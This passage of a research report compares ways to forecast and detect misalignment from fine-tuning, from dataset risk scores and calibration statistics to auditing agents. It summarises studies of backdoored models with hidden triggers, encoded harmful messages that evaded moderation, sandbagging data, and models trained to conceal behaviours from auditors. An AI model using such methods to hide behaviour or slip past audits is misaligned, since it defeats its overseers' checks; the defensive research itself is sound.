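2. The average rise is larger than harmless training would produce. The team fine-tuned each model on the six harmless datasets and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting changes. The rise must exceed μ + Kσ, with K set separately for each model so that at most 5% of harmless cases held back for checking would pass.

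Statistical significance alone would be too easy to reach, because with 200 questions a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. Almost any training changes a model's answers a little, and a company does not want to refuse customers over such small changes.

The rule still counts some very small effects as failures. On a model that hardly changes after harmless training, the second threshold is close to zero, and 15% of the failures outside the harmless datasets were average rises of less than one percentage point. A company would probably not refuse a customer over so small a rise. The main results do not depend on these cases. When the team also required a rise of more than two percentage points, 81 of the 95 failures in the test set remained, and the forecasts became slightly more accurate.

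The labels are fairly stable too. When the team simulated asking the same trained models the same questions again, 2.2% of all labels changed, as did 5.9% of the labels that marked a failure. With four times as many answers per question, about 0.5% changed. The simulation covers only the randomness in a model's answers, so it does not show how many labels would change if the team retrained the models, which a company would also want to know.

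### Four signals and a regression

Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets. Every test case combines one of these models with one of these datasets, so both are new to the forecaster. The test set has 426 cases, 95 of them failures, though they come from only 27 pairs of model and dataset and are far from independent. The team fitted the forecaster on 2,336 cases from the other 12 models and 20 other datasets. It uses four signals, all available before the new job runs:

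- α is how often the failure mode appeared in the earlier fine-tuning runs. Some failures are much more common than others whatever the data.
- γ is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards the failure in question. GPT-5 samples the data, usually 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, and writes a report of up to 200 words on any bad patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some examples and gives a score from 0 to 100, which the team averages over five readings.
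- B is the highest γ that the dataset gets for any of the failure modes. The team included it because of emergent misalignment.
- b is how often the model already picks the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into one probability, combines them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

The formula measures each signal in standard deviations from its average across the training cases. The published weights give a probability of 12% when all four signals are at their averages, and 48% when γ and B are each one standard deviation higher.

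γ has a minus sign in the formula because it is nearly the same measurement as B, with a correlation of 0.97, and the regression uses one to correct the other. The sign does not mean that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely. When the team dropped γ and refitted the formula, the forecasts were just as good. A company should therefore not read the individual weights as explanations, for instance when it tells a customer why it refused a job.

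### How good the probabilities were

The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on the test set, with a one-standard-error range of 0.774 to 0.827. When the team balanced the test set so that half the cases were failures, the forecaster classified 69.7% of all cases correctly, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves about three in ten wrong.

The next table compares it with other methods, ordered by Brier score. Inkling is an open-weights model that the team tried with and without training on the forecasting task. The constant forecast gives every case a 22% probability of failure, which is the failure rate in the test set. Its Brier score is calculated from the case counts.

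| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The same 22% for every case | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, trained on its own written reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, with the four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did. But its Brier score was the worst in the table, and worse than that of a forecaster giving every case the same number. Like the inflated score in the invented example, its forecasts are good enough for choosing which jobs to review, but not for weighing against costs.

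The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol because its prompt described the rule for a failure in words but did not include how large a rise harmless training produces on each model. The regression was trained on labels that already accounted for this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference but have not tested how much of the gap it explains.

The Brier score mixes ranking and calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of world events, points out that a forecaster can do well on it and still be overconfident. The expected calibration error measures calibration more directly. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size, compares each group's average forecast with the share of its cases that failed, and averages the gaps. The regression's error was 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier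 models that the team prompted directly. An average gap of five percentage points is good, but it could still matter to a company whose threshold is 10%, because a job with a forecast of 12% might belong to a group that fails 7% of the time.

Asking a strong model to predict the failure did not work. The team gave 17 frontier models a description of the target model, the failure mode and 100 training examples, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, which is worse than chance. Prompted models can do better on a somewhat different task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 86% of trials, a prompted model picked a behaviour that the data induced, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing.

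Evidence from other training runs helped prompted models most. When Chen and colleagues showed three of them how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUROCs rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found much the same in a study of 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models to show one trait at a time and measured how the other traits shifted. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts correlated with the measured shifts at about 0.35, whereas the shifts in the other two models after the same fine-tuning correlated with them at 0.71. A company could therefore train a small, cheap model on a customer's file first, but that requires a training run for every job, which screening is supposed to avoid.

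### A probability for the dataset more than for the model

Part of the AUROC of 0.801 comes from separating common failures from rare ones, which can be done without the dataset. The first signal, α, does not use the dataset and still reaches 0.713 alone, more than any frontier model prompted directly. But a company screening a customer's file needs to know whether that file is more likely than another to cause a particular failure. On that question, α alone scores exactly 0.5. The full set of signals scores 0.792, so the two language models that read the data contribute information that past frequencies cannot.

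The forecaster is much weaker at distinguishing between models. Three of its four signals are the same for every model. Only b differs, and it has a small weight and no clear effect once the analysis accounts for cases that share a dataset. The forecaster will therefore give GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B nearly the same probability of a given failure after training on the same file. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

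That leaves out much of the variation in outcomes. In the training cases, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of it, differences between models for 19%, and particular combinations of model and dataset for 40%, which includes random noise. By the standard that a probability should apply to a stated model and dataset, this forecaster meets the dataset requirement much better than the model requirement.

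Even this result took many training runs. The 2,336 training cases come from 154 pairs of model and dataset, and the definition of failure needs six harmless runs on each model. More cases would help little, since the AUROC levelled off at about 1,000 cases. Companies that already test their customers' finished models, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, could collect outcomes from those tests if they record each result with the data's score.

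### Filtering with the forecasts

Chen and colleagues also used their forecasts to clean datasets. The forecaster first estimates the risk of each failure mode. If any risk is above its normal level for harmless data, a language model prompted with the forecast and the reasons for it removes the examples that show the behaviour. The process repeats until no risk is above its normal level.

The forecasts helped the language model find bad examples in a test on 1,000 examples, half harmless and half containing either sycophantic business advice or sandbagged coding help. The model caught 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them. Some of this improvement may come from the original prompt, which described sycophancy better than sandbagging. With neutral wording and no forecasts, the model caught 9%, and it missed most of the sandbagging in every condition.

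The more important test is whether the cleaned data produces a better model. The team filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat examples, removing 244, and compared the effect with that of removing 244 at random. The table gives the average rise in misaligned answers after training, in percentage points.

| Model | All the data | Filtered with forecasts | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
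| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the rise on all three models, but only the change on Qwen3.5-4B is large enough to take seriously. On GPT-4.1, removing examples at random worked better than filtering, and did so again when the team repeated the selection with a second forecaster. The team has not tested an explanation for this. Ordinary UltraChat data did little harm, so a filter had little to improve. When the team replaced 100 of the 1,000 examples with sycophantic ones, filtering cut the rise by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron.

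All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which is not how customers use models. The team therefore also audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated conversations. GPT-5.5 played the other side for up to 30 turns and graded the behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores more concerning. Across 1,500 conversations per version, the original model averaged 2.82, the model trained on all the data 2.95, and the model trained on the filtered data 2.91. The difference between the last two is negligible. In conversations of up to 10 turns, filtering showed no advantage.

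This does not prove that the filter is useless, because after accounting for similarity between conversations about the same failure mode, the audit does not show that training on all the UltraChat data made GPT-4.1 worse. The bigger problem is that the forecaster learned to predict multiple-choice answers, and nobody has yet shown that its probabilities are accurate for open conversation. A 12% forecast that is well calibrated on the test questions could correspond to a much higher or lower chance of failure in actual use.

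Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap as a limitation of their work. They add that they tested only supervised fine-tuning, only datasets of 1,000 examples, and mainly one way of dividing the models by ability, though random divisions gave similar results. The forecaster also covers only failures that somebody has named in advance. They conclude that more progress is needed before forecasts can reliably guide the choice of training data. That seems right, and even more clearly so when forecasts are used to refuse customers.

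### Earlier attempts to predict a change in behaviour

Researchers had already tried to predict the effects of training data, but mostly without producing a probability of failure. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The method takes the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracts the average when it doesn't, much as Zhang and colleagues did to find their direction for compliance.

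According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to individuate minds in language models, the vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Researchers can also cause or suppress those shifts by adding or subtracting the vector. The vectors seem durable as well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in a model's original training still changed the behaviour of the finished model. That is encouraging for screening, because a company would have to measure the vector before fine-tuning and rely on it afterwards.

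A dataset that pushes a model along the sycophancy vector should make it more sycophantic, so a company could rank datasets by how far they push the model. But that distance is in the units of the model's activations. To turn it into a probability, someone would have to define how much sycophancy counts as a failure, train models on many datasets, and count how often the models failed at each distance, much as Chen Yueh-Han's team did with their four signals.

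Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, came closer to a usable number. (They are a different team from the one that built SQSD.) Their method, MDF, imitates the effect of training without changing any weights. It runs the untrained model on the dataset and averages its activations at the last token of each example. It then adds this average, h, to the model's activations, a, while the model answers test questions:

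new activations = a + k × h

Here k sets the strength of the push. The prediction is the share of answers that show the behaviour. For Qwen3-14B and a dataset that instilled a liking for pandas, computing the prediction took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 2,500 for actual training.

The first four datasets in the table contain innocent-looking text that can give a model a preference for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. For the others, which contain ordinary instructions or code, the rate is the share of unsafe answers. All figures are percentages for Qwen3-14B.

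| Training data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Instructions on safety topics | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions on other topics | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

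Searching the preference datasets for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read them revealed nothing, but MDF correctly predicted a rise for pandas, the UK and Reagan. Its estimates of the size of a change are unreliable, however. The Reagan prediction is far too low, and MDF predicted a rise for New York City when the true rate fell sharply. In the four safety rows, the predictions miss by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change (both averages calculated from the table).

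Choosing k is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but didn't say how a company could choose the value in advance. The predicted rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on k. For the instructions on other topics, it was 46.9% at k = 1, 52.1% at k = 2 and 1.1% at k = 3, where the model's answers became nonsensical.

Even a perfect version of MDF would predict a rate rather than the probability of a failure. A predicted rate of 45% means that the trained model should answer unsafely 45 times in 100. The probability that the true rate is above some limit, such as 50%, also depends on how far such predictions usually miss. A company could work this out from enough past jobs, but eight rows are too few. MDF requires a model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot get for closed models, but this matters less here because a company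 screening jobs on its own models has them.

Other recent work is further from providing a probability. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a dataset of human or machine preferences. This produces a list of things a model might learn, such as flattery or heavy formatting, for a person to approve or remove. A reviewer could use the list to decide where to look, but it does not include how likely the model is to learn each item.

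In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field and measured the same behaviour in others. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the rate in the new field was close to a straight-line function of the rate in the original one, and roughly the same line fit different models. For models left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. This could spare a company some tests in other fields, but the prediction requires measuring a model's behaviour after training.

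## Third view: only tests of the trained model can settle the matter

A score computed before training is a forecast of how the model will behave, and a company that waits until training has finished can test the model itself. People who hold this view can still use data scores for initial screening, for example to choose which jobs to test most thoroughly, but they would not treat a good data score as grounds for releasing a model.

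### The same data in different models

One reason is that the same data can do very different things to different models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on the same thirteen datasets with the same settings. All thirteen were meant to cause emergent misalignment. The team then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects other than the one in the training data. For each kind, they express the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

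shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards has a shift of 0.5.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The highest and lowest figures need some caution because Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from incompetence, and LoRA adapts only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Of the other two models, Llama still shifted about four times as much as Gemma.

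Models differ in which kinds of misbehaviour they develop as well as in how fragile they are overall, so a company can't correct the data score by measuring each model's fragility once. Gemma-4-31B, for example, hardly changed on seven of the eight kinds of misbehaviour but shifted by 0.425 on deception. The effect of the data also depends on the training method. According to *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Gemma2 resisted unsafe data in supervised fine-tuning but not in methods that train on preferences between answers.

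### Harm that appears only under some prompts

A model can also behave well in most conversations and badly in a few. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the system prompt asked for answers to the same questions formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

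A data score gives a company one number for the whole fine-tuning job and no way to find the prompts that matter. A tester with access to the trained model can try many prompts and use the training data to choose them. Without the training data as a guide, a tester would probably have passed this model.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that any defence which looks for individual harmful examples, either in the training data or in later use, is fundamentally limited. Their argument makes it less likely that a better filter for single examples would be enough, though it does not rule out scores for whole datasets.

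### The price of waiting

Training is also a small expense compared with the harm of releasing a harmful model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) paid OpenAI an average of $120 for each model they fine-tuned. Testing a model with a simple AI agent cost about $1, and giving the agent extra tools cost more.

A company that sells fine-tuning would carry out most of these runs anyway, and its customers would pay for them. Waiting therefore adds the cost of the tests and of any refused runs the company does not charge for. At these prices, for example, testing 100 jobs and refusing five would cost $100 for the tests and $600 in lost fees. A single model that helps somebody commit a serious crime could easily cost far more.

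### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

The experiment by Egler and her co-authors is the most direct comparison so far between judging a job by its data and judging it by the trained model as well. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job. It can question the model from before training as well as the fine-tuned one, so it can tell what the training changed. The full set of tools lets it:

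- read examples from the dataset one at a time;
- get a summary of the whole dataset from other models, which go through it in chunks and pick out anything suspicious;
- put the same question to both models;
- run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study, with changes to suit what it has found in the data;
- write and run Python code, for instance to decode text.

The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, and typically finishes in about 20 steps. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10 with supporting evidence. It is instructed to give a 9 or 10 only for severe and systematic safety failures.

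The eight harmful fine-tunes reproduce attacks from earlier research on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They include models that misbehave only after a hidden trigger, models that exchange encoded harmful messages, and a model whose harmful examples were a tiny part of an ordinary dataset. All eight got past the existing defences, and OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the datasets.

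The five benign fine-tunes used two sets of general assistant answers (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, so each set of tools was used in 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 audits of benign ones.

The table shows the share of harmful audits that the agent detected at three false positive rates. "Fixed requests" are the 330 harmful requests unchanged, and "adapted requests" are the version the agent can change.

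| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Fixed requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools except Python | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
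| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 23.1% of the harmful audits from the data alone and 56.2% with all the tools. An agent that could question the models but not see the data did little better than chance, because it did not know what to ask. The experiment therefore supports testing the trained model and examining the data together.

The transcripts show how reading the training data and testing the model work together. In one audit, the agent worked out a code from a few training examples and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer. With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. It did worst on a fine-tuned model whose training data had no visible connection to the misbehaviour.

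### Better detection from a worse ranking

By contrast, the AUROC fell from 0.849 with the data alone to 0.811 with all the tools. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, while a strict gate uses only the first few per cent of that range.

The published figures imply that, at false positive rates above 5%, the agent with only the data detects 87% or 88% of harmful audits on average, while the agent with all the tools detects 82% or 83%. The extra tools raised the scores of many harmful fine-tunes to the top of the scale, above nearly all the harmless ones. But they also raised the scores of some harmless fine-tunes into the same range as those of the harmful ones that the agent had failed to expose.

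Which agent is better therefore depends on the decision. A company that refuses customers automatically cannot tolerate many false alarms, so it should prefer the agent with all the tools. If it only wants to pick out the riskier half of its jobs to examine more closely, reading the data works at least as well and needs no training run. An agent that only reads the data produces a data risk score, and only one of the nine sets of tools in the study ranked the fine-tunes better. Although the study mostly supports the third view, this result is rather good evidence for the first.

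### One false alarm in 100

The 56.2% is much less certain than it looks, because the 1% false positive rate is based on one false positive in 100 benign audits. If the audits were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the upper end, the company would wrongly refuse about one harmless customer in 18.

The audits were not independent, because they covered only five benign fine-tunes, 20 times each. In the extreme case where every audit of the same fine-tune gave the same verdict, the experiment would amount to five trials, and even five trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 52%. The real uncertainty lies between that of five trials and that of 100 independent ones. The study needs many more harmless datasets, because more audits of the same five fine-tunes would hardly reduce this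 uncertainty.

The detection rate is also sensitive to the score of a single benign audit. Scores are whole numbers, and the 1% false positive rate corresponds to a threshold of 9. The published rates imply that 10 harmful audits scored 10 and 80 scored 9, while one benign audit scored 9 and none scored 10. If a second benign audit had scored 9, a company with a strict 1% limit would have had to raise its threshold to 10, and detection would have dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%.

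Something like this probably explains the odd result without Python. Removing that tool cut detection at the 1% point to 4.2% but left the AUROC unchanged and detection at the 5% point almost unchanged. Python is unlikely to matter so much at one threshold and so little at the next. The 56.2% is also the best of nine results at the 1% point, and its threshold was set on the same audits used to measure it, so a new set of jobs would probably give a lower figure.

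Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agent also found weakened safeguards after training on Alpaca, much as Qi and colleagues had. These are errors if the aim is to catch attackers, but not if it is to catch safety degradation. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model.

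Combining several audits seems to help. In another version, a lead agent read the reports of ten audits and then investigated further. When it could only inspect the data and question both models, it detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The false-alarm rate of zero was measured on the same five benign fine-tunes, so it deserves as much caution as the 1% figure.

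Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably be better at decoding messages and following up clues. It might also find more weaknesses in harmless models, so the false positive rate might not improve. Attackers can adapt too. The team's own attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Audits since then

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested auditing agents on more models in *AuditBench*, though on a somewhat different task. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An agent investigates a model without seeing its training data, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When agents could only talk to the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this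 to 58.0%.

More tools did not always help here either. Agents often did not use helpful ones or followed false leads from noisy ones. On the hardest type of model, average success was 22.2%, and nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent worse. Because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, the benchmark gives no false positive rate, and a company could not use it to set a gate.

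Another approach is to make the trained model generate a description of what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such a model generate this description. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, about the same as the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

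The team also tested the add-on on nine models that had been covertly trained in ways that can look harmless in the data. One of its five guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts, and it exposed seven of the nine models at least once. But it also tends to report behaviours that models do not have. Shenoy and colleagues list its high false positive rate as a limitation, which is serious for a tool used as a gate.

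Some methods can detect harmful training before the model produces harmful output. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after training and filters out changes that concern only style. On a very small model, it perfectly separated harmless fine-tunes from those whose data contained 1% harmful medical advice. A test of the models' answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

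Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, look only at the weights. They first train reference models on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. Their method, TRACE, then approximates a new model's change in weights as a mixture of the harmful and the non-harmful references, and scores the harmful share:

score = c_harmful / (c_harmful + c_other)

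where the two c's are the amounts of each reference in the mixture. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four tests on ordinary harmful fine-tuning. On models with a hidden trigger it was 0.232, which is far worse than chance and means that the method usually ranked these models as safer than harmless ones. When the team added references with the same kind of trigger, it rose to 0.721.

Bao and colleagues also ran CANARY on their own, larger models, where its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. They had to adapt the method and used different data, so this is not a strict replication, but it suggests that a perfect result reported by a method's inventor on small models may not hold when other researchers test the method.

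*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The comparison can reveal signs of what fine-tuning changed, even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. These signs could help a human or AI auditor decide where to look.

### The case for scoring early

One reply from those who prefer to score the data is that every test after training requires paying for a full training run. The expense matters little for an average job at $120, but it matters more for jobs with millions of examples and when attackers submit many variants to learn which ones pass.

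Critics of this view can also object that testing after training means creating the harmful model first. For a closed model this worry seems fairly minor, because the customer cannot use the model until it passes the tests. The worry is more serious if the company lets customers use partly trained versions, or if somebody could steal the weights.

The most important reply is that tests after training also miss hidden behaviour. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code showed no misalignment on the standard questions. The team also trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Even after the full 10,000, models could still be misaligned on code-related prompts. A single test score can also miss other changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on either of two datasets scored zero on a popular eight-question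 test for emergent misalignment, although one dataset had increased discrimination and the other deception.

A test of the trained model is another imperfect measurement, with its own misses and false alarms, rather than a final verdict. Reading the data can even work better. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, if a company had tolerated no false alarms, the agent with only the data would have caught 18.1% of harmful audits, and the agent with every tool would have caught 6.2%.

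Using both the data score and the full test makes sense, but the order matters. If every job gets the full test, the score can only add to what the company catches. If the company saves money by testing only the jobs with high scores, it will never test a harmful job that scored low. If a score flags 70% of harmful jobs and the test then catches 56% of those, the company stops only 39% of harmful jobs. Even a score used only to choose which jobs to test therefore needs a measured miss rate.

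## Does a score that ranks well also give correct probabilities?

A score that ranks well can still give wrong probabilities. In Britain, two formulas, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. In a study of 2 million patients, Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 compared with 0.771 for QRISK2. But *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that Framingham overestimated the risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a health service that chose Framingham for its higher AUROC would treat 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 it would treat using QRISK2.

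AUROC cannot detect this kind of error because it depends only on which case in each pair has the higher score. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order, such as doubling them all or dividing them all by 100, therefore leaves the AUROC the same. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a formula that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUROC would not change, but doctors following it would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. A gate that refuses jobs above 10% would likewise accept every job if its scores were divided by 100.

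### Four levels of calibration

An example with invented numbers shows what AUROC does not measure. Suppose a company used its score to sort 1,000 fine-tuning jobs into five groups of 200, then trained and tested the resulting models.

| Group | Predicted risk | Observed failure rate | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 30 | 16 |
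| 4 | 35% | 20% | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 70% | 45% | 140 | 90 |
| All | 25.4% | 15.4% | 254 | 154 |

The score ranks the groups perfectly and has an AUROC of 0.82, but every probability is too high. Medical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each harder to reach than the last.

Mean calibration requires the average prediction to equal the overall failure rate. It is measured by the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which is the number of failures divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities and is ideally 1. Here it is 154/254, or 0.61. Mean calibration is a very weak requirement, because a score could meet it by giving every job the same probability of 15.4%.

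Weak calibration also requires the right amount of spread. To check it, one fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so that high risks are too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high overall. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, three statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe the same regression as a basic calibration check for medical AI.

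In the invented example, the slope is about 0.87 and the intercept about −0.88. The slope is fairly close to 1, so the spread of the predictions is nearly right. The intercept is the bigger problem, because it means the predicted odds of failure are typically about 2.4 times too high (e^0.88 ≈ 2.4).

A company needs to check both O:E and the calibration slope, because one can look good when the other doesn't. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a formula for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its O:E was 1.01, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated the high risks. Their formula for breast cancer recurrence had a reasonable slope of 1.10, but its O:E was 1.27, so it underestimated the risk overall.

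Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense: predicted and observed rates match at every predicted value. A company needs this level if it wants to weigh each job's probability against the consequences of refusing or accepting the job.

Strong calibration requires the probability to be right for every combination of the score's inputs, such as each base model with each kind of data. Suppose a score gives a 12% probability of failure to a group of jobs, half on a model that fails 4% of the time and half on one that fails 20% of the time. The average is correct, so the score is moderately calibrated at 12%, but the probability is wrong for every job. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. A company can partly test for it by checking calibration separately for each base model, if it has enough jobs on each. This seems especially worthwhile for Chen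 and colleagues' forecaster, since it gives nearly the same probability to different models trained on the same file.

### Drawing and reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed failure rate on the vertical axis. Correct probabilities lie on the diagonal. Points below it are predictions that are too high, and points above it are predictions that are too low. In the invented example, the points for the three riskiest groups lie 7, 15 and 25 percentage points below the diagonal.

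Each job either fails or doesn't, so nobody can observe its probability of failure directly. A smoothing method such as loess estimates the failure rate at each predicted value from the outcomes of jobs with similar predictions, giving the most weight to the closest ones. Riley and colleagues recommend drawing the resulting curve with a confidence interval on a square plot, with a histogram of the predictions underneath. The histogram shows where the curve depends on only a handful of cases, even though it may look precise there.

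Many researchers instead sort the cases into ten groups and plot one point for each group, which can hide the worst errors. Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack formula on 38,642 patients. Its probabilities were good up to about 15% and too high above 20%. But most patients had low risks, so nine of the ten groups lay below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. A plot with only those ten points would not show the formula's largest errors, which were for patients with risks above about 40%.

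The number of groups can also change the plot. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide groups and got drastically different plots.

A good calibration curve needs a lot of data, and failures are usually scarce. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If 1% of a company's jobs fail, it would need about 20,000 finished jobs to reach 200 failures. The test set in Chen and colleagues' study has 95 failures, so its calibration plot can support only rough conclusions, especially as many of those failures come from the same trained models.

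### Why grouped errors and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test are weaker

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates over groups of examples, so it depends on the choice of groups. It is also biased upward in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated score will not match the observed rate exactly in each group, and these chance differences do not cancel out because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

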